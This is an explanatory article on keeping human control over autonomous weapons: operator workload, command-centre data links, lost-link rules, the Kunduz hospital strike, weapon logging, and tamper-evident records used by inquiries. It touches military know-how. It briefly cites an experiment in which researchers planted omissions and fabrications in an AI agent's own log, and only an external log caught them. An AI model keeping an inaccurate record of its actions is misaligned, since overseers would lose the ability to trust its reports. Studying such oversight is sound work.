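If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 15 seconds, one operator can handle 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 drones. The operator spends 15 seconds on the first drone and 15 on each of the other four, then returns to the first just as its 60 seconds run out.

This works only if the drones' alerts come one at a time. Suppose all five drones are searching the same area when a convoy appears, and each begins a 20-second dive that will continue unless the operator stops it. The operator takes 15 seconds to examine the first target, and the other four drones strike before the operator has finished examining the second. Alerts tend to coincide because the drones are reacting to the same event.

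Alerts often overlap even when they are unrelated. Each of the operator's five drones needs attention for 15 seconds in every 75, or a fifth of the time. While the operator is busy with one, the chance that at least one of the other four also needs attention is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time. If a drone waits 15 seconds on average, the estimate falls from five to three (60 ÷ 30 + 1). Drones wait because an operator can solve only one complex problem at a time, and they wait longer when the operator doesn't notice that they need help. In a simulated mission against air defences, with four drones per person, including these waits cut the estimated capacity by up to 67%, mainly because of unnoticed problems. For highly automated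 drones that needed the operator only for exceptions, the estimate still fell by 36%.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. An operator supervising as many drones as the simple formula allows would be busy all the time. If each drone takes a fifth of the operator's time, a 70% limit allows three drones. Even the corrected formula gives only an upper bound.

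Experiments have produced very different figures for how many aircraft or robots one person can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled between one and 12 aircraft. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in a search task studied by Olsen and Wood, but it found no such plateau in some other tasks. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, although the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

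Such large numbers are possible because one command can go to a whole group. If a 15-second order moves ten drones, it takes 1.5 seconds of the operator's time per drone, and the simple formula gives a fan-out of 41. Group commands save time on steering, but an operator who has to judge whether each of ten objects is a tank or a tractor still has to look at each one. The number of drones one person can manage in a search exercise is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks one person can supervise.

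The display can make the queue easier to manage. *FleetScape* (2026) notes that many interfaces scatter information across camera feeds, status panels and maps, which makes it hard to keep a coherent picture of the fleet. A single list of attacks, with the one that has the least time left to stop it at the top, would at least show the operator where to look first. Operators may also misjudge how long they have. In *From One to Many* (2024), more active robots and longer sessions raised participants' emotional arousal, and the results suggested that even inactive robots in view can alter a person's sense of time. Designers could also limit how many drones may dive at once to the number the operator can check.

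Adding a second operator helps if each knows what the other is doing. In *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), 18 people worked in pairs with nine small ground robots that pushed objects to marked places. The results favoured letting partners both talk and see each other's actions on a shared display. Patel and colleagues also cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which operators did better when each had their own robots than when they shared a pool. Assigning each weapon to one operator also makes clear who must press stop. But a convoy may set off all of one operator's alerts while the other has none, so the idle operator needs a quick way to take over some of those alerts.

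## What a distant command centre receives

The command centre could pass some of those alerts to the idle operator, but only if its staff can see who is overloaded. An operator who sees only their own drones cannot know that. Most of a commander's decisions also concern several weapons or a whole mission, while an operator's usually concern one attack.

### Decisions about a whole mission

The commander sets the area, duration and target types before launch, based on facts that go out of date at different speeds. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft has just found no civilian traffic in the search area. A bus travelling at 10 metres a second covers 12 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the aircraft's report is almost no evidence of whether there will be civilian traffic in the last minutes of the drone's search. The commander could shorten the search or arrange for someone to watch the roads.

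The commander also has to judge the expected harm to civilians across all the attacks. Suppose five operators each accept a 10% chance that their attack will kill a civilian. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one attack kills a civilian is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A commander choosing between five drones and some other method needs this combined risk, which none of the operators' screens shows.

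During the mission, the commander keeps forces out of each other's way and decides whether to suspend or end the attacks. The commander may stop them because of outside news, such as a ceasefire, or a pattern in the weapons' reports. An operator might put one mistaken attack on a tractor down to bad luck, but three in an hour, under three different operators, suggest a fault in the classifier and are a reason to ground every drone that uses it.

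| Stage | Commander's decision | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Set the area, duration and target types | Dates and sources of the map and no-strike list; the classifier's results in similar places |
| Before | Accept or reject the expected civilian harm | People likely to be within reach of the blast; the weapon's error rate; the military value of the targets |
| During | Move forces or reassign work | Positions of weapons and friendly forces; intended targets; each operator's waiting alerts |
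| During | Suspend or end the mission | Faults, breaches of the limits, reports of civilians, and confirmation that each weapon has received a stop order |
| After | Attack again, change the limits or ground the weapon | What the weapon hit, pictures from another source and any evidence of civilian harm |

### Choosing what to send over a slow link

Little of this data has to be live video, which may need 5 megabits a second. Jamming or distance may leave a link that carries only 250 kilobits a second, so a minute of video would take 20 minutes to arrive. Heavier compression might make the video fit, but it could remove the details that distinguish a tractor from a tank.

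The table gives one possible priority order. The sizes are illustrative, and the times exclude the signal's travel time and the time needed to send the extra data that radios add.

| Priority | Message | Size | Time on a 250-kilobit link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop order, or the weapon's confirmation of one | 100 bytes | 0.003 seconds |
| 2 | Notice of an intended attack, with the target's coordinates and type and the time to impact | 200 bytes | 0.006 seconds |
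| 3 | Exception, such as people in the blast area or a lost position fix | 200 bytes | 0.006 seconds |
| 4 | Routine status, such as position, mode and time left | 200 bytes | 0.006 seconds |
| 5 | Still picture of the target | 100 kilobytes | 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | Ten seconds of video | 6.25 megabytes | 200 seconds |

Routine status reports rank above pictures because they use almost no bandwidth and show that the link still works. A commander who received only reports of exceptions could not tell whether silence meant that the mission was uneventful or that the radio had failed.

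Even with this order, a warning could wait 3.2 seconds, about a sixth of a 20-second dive, if people enter the blast area just after the drone starts sending a picture. Splitting the picture into 10-kilobyte pieces and sending urgent messages between them cuts the longest wait to about 0.3 seconds.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a similar filter for long missions. The system's log would compress uneventful hours and highlight change or ambiguity. It would cover internal events, such as a lost sensor or unexpected surroundings, and external ones, such as a collision or the use of force. But a drone that confidently labels a tractor as a tank detects no ambiguity, so it should report every intended attack, however high the classifier's confidence.

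### When the link returns

Suppose the link fails for ten minutes while the drone produces a status message every second and a still picture every ten seconds. The backlog would take 196 seconds to send. If the drone sends the oldest items first while producing new ones at the same rate, the command centre needs almost five minutes to catch up, and everything it receives in the meantime is out of date.

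Sending the newest items first avoids this. The current status arrives almost at once and the latest picture about three seconds later. The drone should then send a list of any attacks it made during the silence, followed by any exceptions that still matter. The rest can wait in the drone's storage.

The display also needs to show when the drone observed something, because the data may arrive much later. A picture taken at 10:02 that arrives at 10:12 should have "10 minutes old" written across it. For a moving object, the map should also show how far it could have travelled since it was seen. If a truck was travelling at 10 metres a second a minute ago, it could now be anywhere within 600 metres of where it was, assuming it has not sped up, so the map should show a circle of that radius instead of a point. These ages will be wrong if the drone's clock has drifted, so the drone and the command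 centre should compare clocks when they reconnect.

An approval to attack should have an expiry time, so that a drone cannot act on an expired one when it reconnects. A stop order should remain in force until someone with authority cancels it.

### What the weapon does without a link

A drone that loses contact can continue its mission within its limits, keep flying without attacking, or return home. If it continues, nobody can order it to stop if a ceasefire begins. But an enemy can prevent a drone that holds fire from attacking by jamming its link.

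What a drone does after losing the link should depend on what the command centre was contributing through it. For an attack on a warship far from civilian shipping, the commander may have made every decision before launch, so losing the link changes little. In a town, the ability to cancel may be one of the precautions that made the attack acceptable, so the drone should not start an attack without it.

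Between these cases, the commander could give permission that expires, for example by letting the drone start attacks for up to two minutes after its last contact. The right period depends on how soon civilians could arrive. Designers need a separate rule for a drone already in its dive, since turning away at the last moment could make it crash where it would do more harm.

Whichever rule applies, the command centre's staff must know it before launch so they can work out what a drone that has gone out of contact is probably doing. They also need a backup way to reach the drone, such as another radio or a relay aircraft, and a fixed point at which to switch to the backup.

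### Advance control directives

Devitt suggests writing such decisions into an advance control directive, a kind of contract that a commander settles before deployment. It governs what an autonomous system may do while people cannot intervene. The idea is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

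Before the directive is written, commanders would practise with the system in simulation, slowed down if it acts faster than people can follow and sped up if it spends weeks doing very little. They would learn its capabilities, the conditions that make it halt and how it reports its confidence. The directive would also cover inaction. One of Devitt's examples is an autonomous vessel that comes across a stranded boat and would have to reveal its position to help.

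Devitt does not prescribe what a directive should contain. For the drone in this example, it might set the search area and the 20-minute limit, permit attacks only on armoured vehicles, and end that permission two minutes after the last contact. It should also list the information the commander relied on, including the date of the no-strike list. Devitt argues that a commander who was given only part of the relevant information cannot bear moral responsibility for the result.

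Devitt cites a review by Morrison that found extensive evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, do not lead to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and conversations beforehand rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions and that the machine will not change its mind.

That answers only part of the objection, because a machine will also follow its instructions faithfully in a situation nobody foresaw. The directive could require it to hold fire in any situation the instructions don't cover, but the machine would have to recognise that it was in one.

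### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130U gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Doctors Without Borders. The aircraft's crew found the target, chose the ammunition and fired. Drake calls the gunship semi-autonomous in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, but no automatic function selected the hospital. The case is useful here as evidence about headquarters and their links to a distant weapon. The main source is Hickman's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2015), the official inquiry led by a US Army major general.

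US special forces were helping Afghan troops retake the city from the Taliban. An Afghan unit planned to raid a compound of the country's intelligence service, believing the Taliban held it. The hospital was about 400 metres away.

The gunship took off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing or a map of protected sites. The air headquarters emailed the crew a file that showed the hospital's location, but the aircraft's satellite data link failed before the file arrived. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a set of training slides, explains that the failure also cut off text chat and live video. Voice radio still worked. Nobody at the headquarters checked that the crew had the file or tried to pass on its contents by radio. Investigators found the email on a crew member's computer with a receipt time of 15:26 on 4 October, about 37 hours after the attack began.

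The crew had the correct coordinates of the intended target, but the aircraft was flying a wide orbit to avoid missiles, which made its sensors less accurate. When the crew entered the coordinates, the camera pointed at an open field. The crew searched nearby and settled on the hospital, the only large compound they could see in the area. When the aircraft later moved overhead, a sensor operator entered the coordinates again and saw the real target. The operator told the others and asked for confirmation before anyone declared people hostile.

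The navigator asked the ground force for a description of the target but told them that the coordinates led to a field, leaving out the new result. The ground force described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the only gate the crew could see at the real target was a vehicle gate on the south side. The crew decided that the hospital matched. They did not know that the controller on the ground could see neither compound and was passing on a description from Afghan partners. The ground force's video receiver was also not working, because they were short of batteries.

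Headquarters staff had the hospital's coordinates. The hospital had been on the US no-strike list for almost a year, and at least 35 people had received its coordinates by email. One operations officer remembered seeing them on a piece of paper at least two days before the attack, according to The Washington Times (2016). But until 02:07 nobody outside the aircraft knew the coordinates of the building the crew was watching. The special operations headquarters thought the Afghan unit was going to a prison in the south of the city and had a drone watching the prison.

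At 02:07 the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to the air headquarters and opened fire less than a minute later. Hickman found that nobody acknowledged the message, read the numbers back or plotted them. According to the training slides, headquarters did acknowledge a call that the gunship was about to fire. Either way, nobody compared the coordinates with the no-strike list, as The Washington Times (2015) also reported.

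By 02:19 a Doctors Without Borders official had phoned the special operations headquarters to say that the hospital was under attack. Headquarters staff asked the gunship's crew for the target's coordinates and received them. Two minutes later they asked whether the fire had affected the trauma centre "to the south". The crew did not know that the trauma centre was the building they were hitting, and answered that all their fire was in and around the T-shaped building.

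The staff now had both sets of coordinates but still thought they marked two separate places. Hickman's report gives two times, 02:25 and 02:33, for when they realised the places were the same. Instead of ordering the gunship to stop, they contacted the ground commander, whose controller radioed the crew. The attack ended at 02:38, after the gunship had fired 211 rounds. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* reports that the investigation found at least 30 deaths and that Doctors Without Borders later raised the number to 42.

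The correct locations did not stop the attack, although the link was fast enough to carry them. A pair of coordinates fits in a few dozen bytes, and the crew sent theirs by voice. If someone had entered them, software at headquarters could have compared them with the no-strike list in well under a second. With an autonomous weapon, this comparison could run automatically as soon as it proposes a target. The weapon could also carry the list on board, but then it should not attack until it has confirmed that the list arrived.

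### How much headquarters should see

Hickman makes a strong argument for sending headquarters more information. The crew watched the area for 68 minutes before firing, and the report finds "reasonable certainty" that a headquarters officer seeing the same video could have recognised the hospital. A headquarters also has lawyers, intelligence analysts and maps that an operator lacks. But Hickman's judgement benefits from hindsight. Staff who expected to see a prison might have accepted the crew's identification, since the crew called the hospital a prison complex.

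More viewers do not always catch more mistakes. If two people check independently and each catches 80% of errors, together they catch 96%. But if each relaxes because the other is watching, and catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, fewer than one attentive person would catch alone. A full video feed also encourages the micromanagement that CSIS warned about.

In Kunduz, the staff's uncertain authority was at least as damaging as their lack of video. In its slides, the Department of Defense asks trainees what level of responsibility headquarters should have for airstrikes, but gives no answer. It also says that staff must verify reports such as the hospital's phone call. Verifying that call took about 20 minutes. Staff need to check because an enemy could phone in false reports to protect its own forces, but they could have paused the attack while they checked. Hickman found no urgent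 threat. When the ground commander authorised the strike, the Afghan convoy it was meant to help was still about nine kilometres from its objective and not under fire. Doctors Without Borders said it was "incomprehensible" that nobody called off the attack.

A better arrangement would let any duty officer in the command centre pause an attack immediately, but the operator would still choose the targets and a named commander would decide whether to resume. A false report would then delay the attack by a few minutes. By default, the command centre would receive notices of intended attacks, exceptions and still pictures, and staff could request video from one weapon when something looked wrong. A pause ordered from the command centre would often arrive too late to stop a drone whose dive lasts 20 seconds, so the drone should send its notice, and the software should check the no-strike list,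 before the dive begins.

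## What the weapon records and how the record is protected

Hickman gives two times, eight minutes apart, for when headquarters staff realised the mistake in Kunduz. An inquiry into an autonomous weapon may need to establish the order of events to within a second. In the bus example, the operator pressed stop 18 seconds into the dive, one second after the last moment at which the drone could still steer clear. If the console's clock ran two seconds slow, its log would put the press at 16 seconds, and the operator would appear to have acted in time and the drone to have failed to respond. Each entry therefore needs the time on the device's own clock and the latest measured difference between that clock and a common reference.

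The table shows what else the record should contain, with illustrative entries for the same dive.

| Entry | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position and movement | Coordinates, height and speed; the turn the software ordered and the turn the drone made | Was the drone inside its permitted area, and did its steering work? |
| Sensor input | The pictures, in the form the classifier received them | What was in front of the camera? |
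| Software | The exact version of the classifier and the decision rule | Which other drones have the same fault? |
| Settings | Target list, area boundary and no-strike list, with their dates | Did the mistake come from the drone or from the data people loaded? |
| Classifications | Armoured vehicle 0.93, truck 0.04, tractor 0.03 | Did the classifier give the right answer any weight? |
| Rules applied | Score above 0.90 for 30 pictures: yes; inside the area: yes; stop command received: no | Why did the software permit the attack? |
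| Commands | Stop pressed, sent, received and carried out, each with its time | At which step did the stop command fail? |
| Link | Delay, signal strength and time of the last message | Could anyone have reached the drone? |
| Faults | Camera restarted four minutes before the dive | Was the equipment working? |
| Outcome | Last picture before impact, and later pictures from another drone | What did the attack hit? |

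The armed force should keep a copy of the exact classifier file installed on each drone, because the classifier's name is not enough to identify it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, warns that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to run on another platform. If the weapon learns during use, the force needs to save a new copy after every change.

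### The operator's screen and actions

The drone's log can show that the software calculated "armoured vehicle, 0.93", but not whether the operator saw it. A menu may have covered the label, or the operator may have been watching another drone. The *Vincennes* data tapes similarly did not show what the captain saw on his console.

The console can record a video of its screen, which anyone can replay. It can also store a list of every change to the display, which takes far less space. However, engineers can redraw the screen from that list only if they have kept the same version of the display software. Either way, each camera picture needs two timestamps, one for when the camera took it and one for when the screen showed it. With a two-second video delay, the operator who pressed stop at 18 seconds was seeing the road as it was at 16 seconds.

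The operator's side of the record includes clicks, zooms, mode changes, acknowledged alerts and radio calls. It should also include attempts that had no effect, such as pressing stop while the console was frozen. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed verifying a ban on autonomous weapons by proving that a person had ordered each attack by a remotely controlled weapon. They suggested filming the operator's hands on the controls and recording codes for the responsible operator and commander, perhaps from physical keys needed to operate the weapon. They accept that it is difficult to prove who gave a command, and if someone used a borrowed key, the log would identify the wrong person.

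When a weapon attacks unless someone stops it, the operator's inaction may matter more than any action the operator takes. Nine seconds without a click could mean that the operator was studying the picture, looking at another drone or away from the desk. A camera on the operator could help investigators tell which, but it could not show what the operator understood. Recording people also changes what they do. Longo notes that review practices shape how operators expect to be judged later. An operator who expects an inquiry may open the details panel just so the log shows it was opened, then close it without reading it.

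### Rerunning the software

Engineers can reproduce the drone's computation if they have the stored picture, the exact classifier and its settings, any random numbers the software used, and whatever it had carried over from earlier pictures, such as its track of the vehicle. If they get 0.93 again, the log probably records accurately what the software calculated. A result of 0.71 would mean something is wrong with the picture, the software version, the drone's hardware or the log. Different computer chips may round numbers slightly differently, so engineers should decide beforehand how large a discrepancy matters.

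Rerunning the classifier may reproduce its result but does not explain it. According to an article in Just Security, people may know what went into a machine-learning system and what came out, but not how the system got from one to the other. A rerun would confirm that the classifier mistook the tractor for an armoured vehicle, but investigators would have to experiment with altered pictures to trace the mistake to the exhaust pipe. A rerun also will not explain why a commander chose that road for the search.

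### Two hours of video

A 1080p colour picture measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and takes 6.2 megabytes at three bytes per pixel. Uncompressed video at 30 pictures a second therefore takes 187 megabytes a second, or about 1.3 terabytes over two hours. Compression to 5 megabits a second reduces the two hours to 4.5 gigabytes, about one three-hundredth of the original size.

Everything else takes up little space by comparison. With five objects per picture, the classifier produces 1.08 million results in two hours. If each result takes 100 bytes, including the alternative labels, they fill 108 megabytes. Dropping the alternative labels would save almost no space.

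Video compression typically stores a complete picture only occasionally and stores only the changes for the pictures in between. It also discards fine detail that viewers rarely notice, which may include a pattern of pixels that affected the classifier. If the original picture scored 0.93 and the compressed copy scores 0.88, an investigator with only the copy would conclude that the rule should have blocked the attack, even though the software followed the rule.

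The recorder can avoid this by keeping exact copies of the few pictures that determined the drone's decision. If the classifier works on pictures reduced to 640 by 640 pixels, each takes 1.2 megabytes. The 30 pictures that satisfied the drone's rule take 37 megabytes, and compressed video can cover the rest of the flight.

For a wider view at full quality, the recorder can hold the last minute of footage in 11 gigabytes of constantly overwritten memory and save that minute permanently when something important happens. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests keeping the period from just before target selection until shortly after the order to attack. The saved recording should start well before target selection, because the classifier may have labelled the same vehicle a tractor half a minute earlier.

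Recording triggered by events also depends on the weapon detecting them. A drone that flies over a group of people without recognising them as people will save nothing. The weapon should therefore record at low quality throughout the flight and save full-quality samples at random moments. Engineers need those samples to estimate how often the classifier misses things, because the triggers mostly save what it detected. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), which deals with robots that interact with people, recommends sampled and compressed camera images. One picture a second may be enough for a robot in a care home, but a drone diving at 30 metres a second covers 30 metres between pictures.

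### Flight recorders and the ethical black box

Aviation has the longest experience with such devices. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) dates the introduction of flight recorders on larger aircraft to 1958. The first recorders stored the time, navigation data and the pilots' control movements. Modern ones record more than 1,000 measurements, including the headings, speeds and altitudes selected on the autopilot. An investigator can therefore compare what the pilots did, what they had told the automation to do and how the aircraft moved.

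In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that robots should carry a recorder because it is critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident. A 2022 draft standard specifies a file format for the recorder's data. It has fields for the robot's maker, the person responsible for the robot, sensor readings, camera pictures, commands to the motors and the positions they reached. It also has fields for the robot's decision and the reason for it, and for the times on the recorder's clock and the robot's clock, in case the two disagree.

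Data flows only from the robot to the box, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. That is a sensible rule for a weapon as well. Other parts of the draft would need to change:

- Nearly all the operational fields are optional, including the decision and its reason. A recorder could comply while storing nothing about why a drone attacked.
- When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. On a drone that returns and flies again, this could erase an attack before anyone had asked about it, so the recorder should lock the relevant entries until someone has copied them.
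- Each record carries a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents. This catches accidental damage, but someone who edits the record can simply calculate a new one.

Winfield's group has also tested the box in staged accidents. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers investigated it using witness interviews and the box's data. Unlike a staged accident, a drone's explosion may destroy the recorder.

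### When the weapon destroys its recorder

Much of the record can be kept off the drone. The launch crew can copy the software, target list and boundary before take-off, and the console stores what its screen shows, so only what the drone senses and computes in flight is at risk of being lost with it.

For weapons that destroy themselves in an attack, Altmann proposes sending the data to the control station immediately beforehand. A link of 250 kilobits per second can carry 625 kilobytes during a 20-second dive, enough for all the classification results from the dive (300 kilobytes) and three compressed still pictures (100 kilobytes each). Sending the 37 megabytes of exact pictures would take about 20 minutes. A second drone could film the impact, or the first could drop a small memory capsule before diving, but someone would have to find the capsule, possibly behind enemy lines. Altmann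 acknowledges that the rules for self-destructing weapons still need work.

None of this helps if the weapon has no radio. On 6 July 2026 Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones had cameras and small computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. Ukrainian experts and officials believe people programmed each drone to fly to a chosen place, where it picked its final target itself. If so, the drones were autonomous weapons. Their launch crew could not receive any records from them, and whatever they had stored was left in a city under Ukrainian control.

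### A hash chain with three entries

The people who keep a record may have reasons to change it. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short code, or fingerprint. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint also depends on every earlier entry.

A toy version computes each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 3, adding the number of seconds in the new entry, and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

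| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drone detects a vehicle in the blast area at 7 seconds | 0 × 3 + 7 = 7 | 07 |
| 2. Alert appears on the operator's screen at 9 seconds | 7 × 3 + 9 = 30 | 30 |
| 3. Operator presses stop at 18 seconds | 30 × 3 + 18 = 108 | 08 |

Suppose someone changes the time of the alert from 9 to 14 seconds to protect the operator. An investigator who repeats the calculation for entry 2 gets 7 × 3 + 14 = 35, but the log has 30. The forger might replace the 30 with 35. Entry 3 then gives 35 × 3 + 18 = 123, so its fingerprint should be 23, but the log has 08. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every fingerprint from the altered entry to the end of the log.

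The toy function is easy to defeat, since changing 9 to 109 would also leave the fingerprint at 30. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries that share one. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, uses SHA-256 and first puts every entry into a fixed format, so that the same content always gives the same fingerprint. It also adds entries one at a time, because if a drone's camera and radio software both wrote at once and continued from the same fingerprint, the chain would break even though nobody had tampered with it.

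### What a valid chain can miss

If the forger recalculates everything, the altered log contains the fingerprints 07, 35 and 23, and every sum is correct. An investigator can detect the change only by knowing that the last fingerprint used to be 08. Deleting the end of the log is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain without entry 3, which held the evidence that the operator tried to stop the attack. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genetic design, therefore recommends storing the latest fingerprint and the number of entries separately from the log. It also allows for a secret key in the calculation, which stops a forger who can change the log but doesn't have the key.

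The key gives little protection if the forger works for the organisation that holds it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) criticises a commercial logging service for relying on trust in the company that runs it, since that trust fails when the company is a party to the dispute. An armed force that holds the key to its own weapons' records is in the same position when one of its attacks is disputed.

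Gubrud and Altmann propose storing the fingerprint separately from the record. The state keeps the full record of an attack, while a sealed device called a "glass box", with hardware and software open to inspection, stores the fingerprint and the time. An international body collects them periodically. The console also sends its fingerprint to a second glass box on the weapon. If that fingerprint is there, the console and the weapon were in contact, and the times should show that the order came before the shot. They designed the scheme for remotely controlled weapons, but the fingerprints would protect an autonomous weapon's record in the same way. Sending a 256-bit fingerprint takes about a thousandth of a second on a 250-kilobit-per-second link. The organisation's staff can still rewrite entries until the fingerprint of those entries has left the organisation's control.

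A fingerprint can't show that an entry was true when the computer wrote it. If an enemy feeds the drone a false satellite-navigation signal, the chain will preserve the wrong position. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an AI agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

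A weapon could have a similar second log, kept by the console or a relay aircraft, that lists messages to and from the drone. Numbering the messages would expose any gap. This second log would cover only events that cause a message. If the drone's software leaves a person who appeared on its camera out of its own log and sends no message, comparing the two logs won't reveal the omission.

The same paper shows why a breach is easier to prove than compliance. An authentic entry recording an attack, compared with a complete list of what the commander had permitted, can show that the weapon exceeded its limits. But even if every entry is authentic and within the limits, the entries cannot show that there was no other attack.

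### Legal and military logging requirements

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*), but it excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the log must cover when someone used the system, which database it searched, what matched and who verified the result (summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). A comparable log for a weapon would show which target list it used and who checked the match.

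Even the civilian duty does not apply yet. An amendment moved its start from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* objects that the rule does not say which records would settle a dispute or who should write them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many serious failures, which come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is also a reason to record a weapon operator's screen.

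In 2025 and 2026, no armed force appears to have published a list of what an autonomous weapon must log in combat, though classified requirements may exist. The closest American document is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). It recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which in testing means recording what the software perceives and decides as well as how the machine moves. But the guidebook concerns testing and is explicitly not a directive. The department's 2024 manual requires testers to collect the data they need to evaluate a system, including data on whether it is traceable, but it does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. As Just Security notes, the law of armed conflict also does not specify what evidence an investigation must collect.

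A manufacturer that has built cognitive instrumentation for tests could leave a reduced version in the weapon it delivers. If it removed the instrumentation entirely, engineers would know more about a test flight than about an attack that killed someone.

### Enemy capture, secrecy and cost

Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted. Experts could view the terrain images the drone used to stay on course, and they said its code showed what kinds of targets it had been trained to recognise. An enemy with that information could disguise its vehicles or work out which places are likely to be attacked next.

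A log is easier to protect than terrain images. The drone has to read its images in flight, so it must carry the key that unlocks them, which a skilled enemy may extract. But the drone only has to write its log. Public-key encryption uses one key to lock data and a different one to unlock it, so the drone can carry the first while the second stays at headquarters. Designers could also have a failed drone erase its memory, but that would destroy the evidence of why it failed.

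Protecting a weapon's records from the enemy can also keep evidence from the public. Much of what is publicly known about how these drones choose targets comes from Ukrainian investigators who could read an unprotected computer. If Russia had encrypted it, the missing antennas would still have suggested autonomy, but nobody outside Russia could have read the target code.

Armed forces have reasons to keep their records secret even from friendly outsiders, because the records reveal how well their sensors work and how their units fight. Altmann proposes releasing the data to the international body only when it no longer matters to the fighting, perhaps months later but not much more than a year. In the meantime, the lodged fingerprints reveal nothing about the contents, and Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole them would get only "strings of gibberish". But their design attaches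 a time to each fingerprint, so a list of thousands would show when and how often a country attacked. Lodging one fingerprint a day for the whole chain would hide this, but a forger would have until the end of the day to alter that day's records.

Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with developing and maintaining remotely controlled weapons, since armed forces already record their attacks. For a large reusable drone, that is probably right. Even 10,000 two-hour flights would produce only 45 terabytes of compressed video. The calculation is different for a disposable drone whose computer costs a few hundred dollars. Storage is still cheap, but a radio for sending the record adds cost and weight, and its signal can reveal the drone's position. Staff also have to collect, decrypt and file the data. A good recorder is cheapest to put in the launcher or the console, which many drones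 share and which remains after the attack.

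## How investigators use the record

Suppose the console's recorder survives and shows that a drone mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle and killed the farmer driving it. Engineers will ask for the log to find out whether the next drone will do the same, and a prosecutor will ask for it to find out whether anyone committed a crime. Learning that the classifier labelled an exhaust pipe as a gun may be enough for the engineers, but it gives the prosecutor almost no evidence about guilt.

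### Four kinds of inquiry

| Inquiry | Who conducts it | What it must show | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety review | The armed force's engineers and safety officers, often with the manufacturer | What failed, and whether other weapons have the same fault | Camera pictures, software version, settings and fault messages |
| Command inquiry into civilian harm | An officer appointed by a commander | What happened, whom the attack harmed, and whether people followed orders and procedures | Orders, warnings, the operator's screen, the no-strike list and survivors' accounts |
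| Criminal investigation | Military police or prosecutors, sometimes from another state or an international court | That a particular person committed a crime with the required state of mind | Who gave each command, what that person had seen, and what others had told them |
| Claim against a state | A court, a claims commission or the governments themselves, after another state or the victims complain | That the state's own agents broke one of its legal obligations and caused the loss | Test results, training, approved limits, checks before the attack and proof of the damage |

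Investigators may not know at first what kind of inquiry they are conducting. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that an inquiry usually starts from the harmful incident, establishes the facts and only then looks for the people responsible. Some armed forces routinely assess every attack, and these assessments can lead to prosecutions or payments to victims. Staff therefore need to treat the record as possible court evidence from the first hour.

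A claim against a state does not require a guilty individual. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability, and the court never ruled on what the ship's officers knew. But the court can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and national courts often grant foreign states immunity. The farmer's family may therefore have to rely on their own government or on a voluntary payment.

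### The duty to investigate

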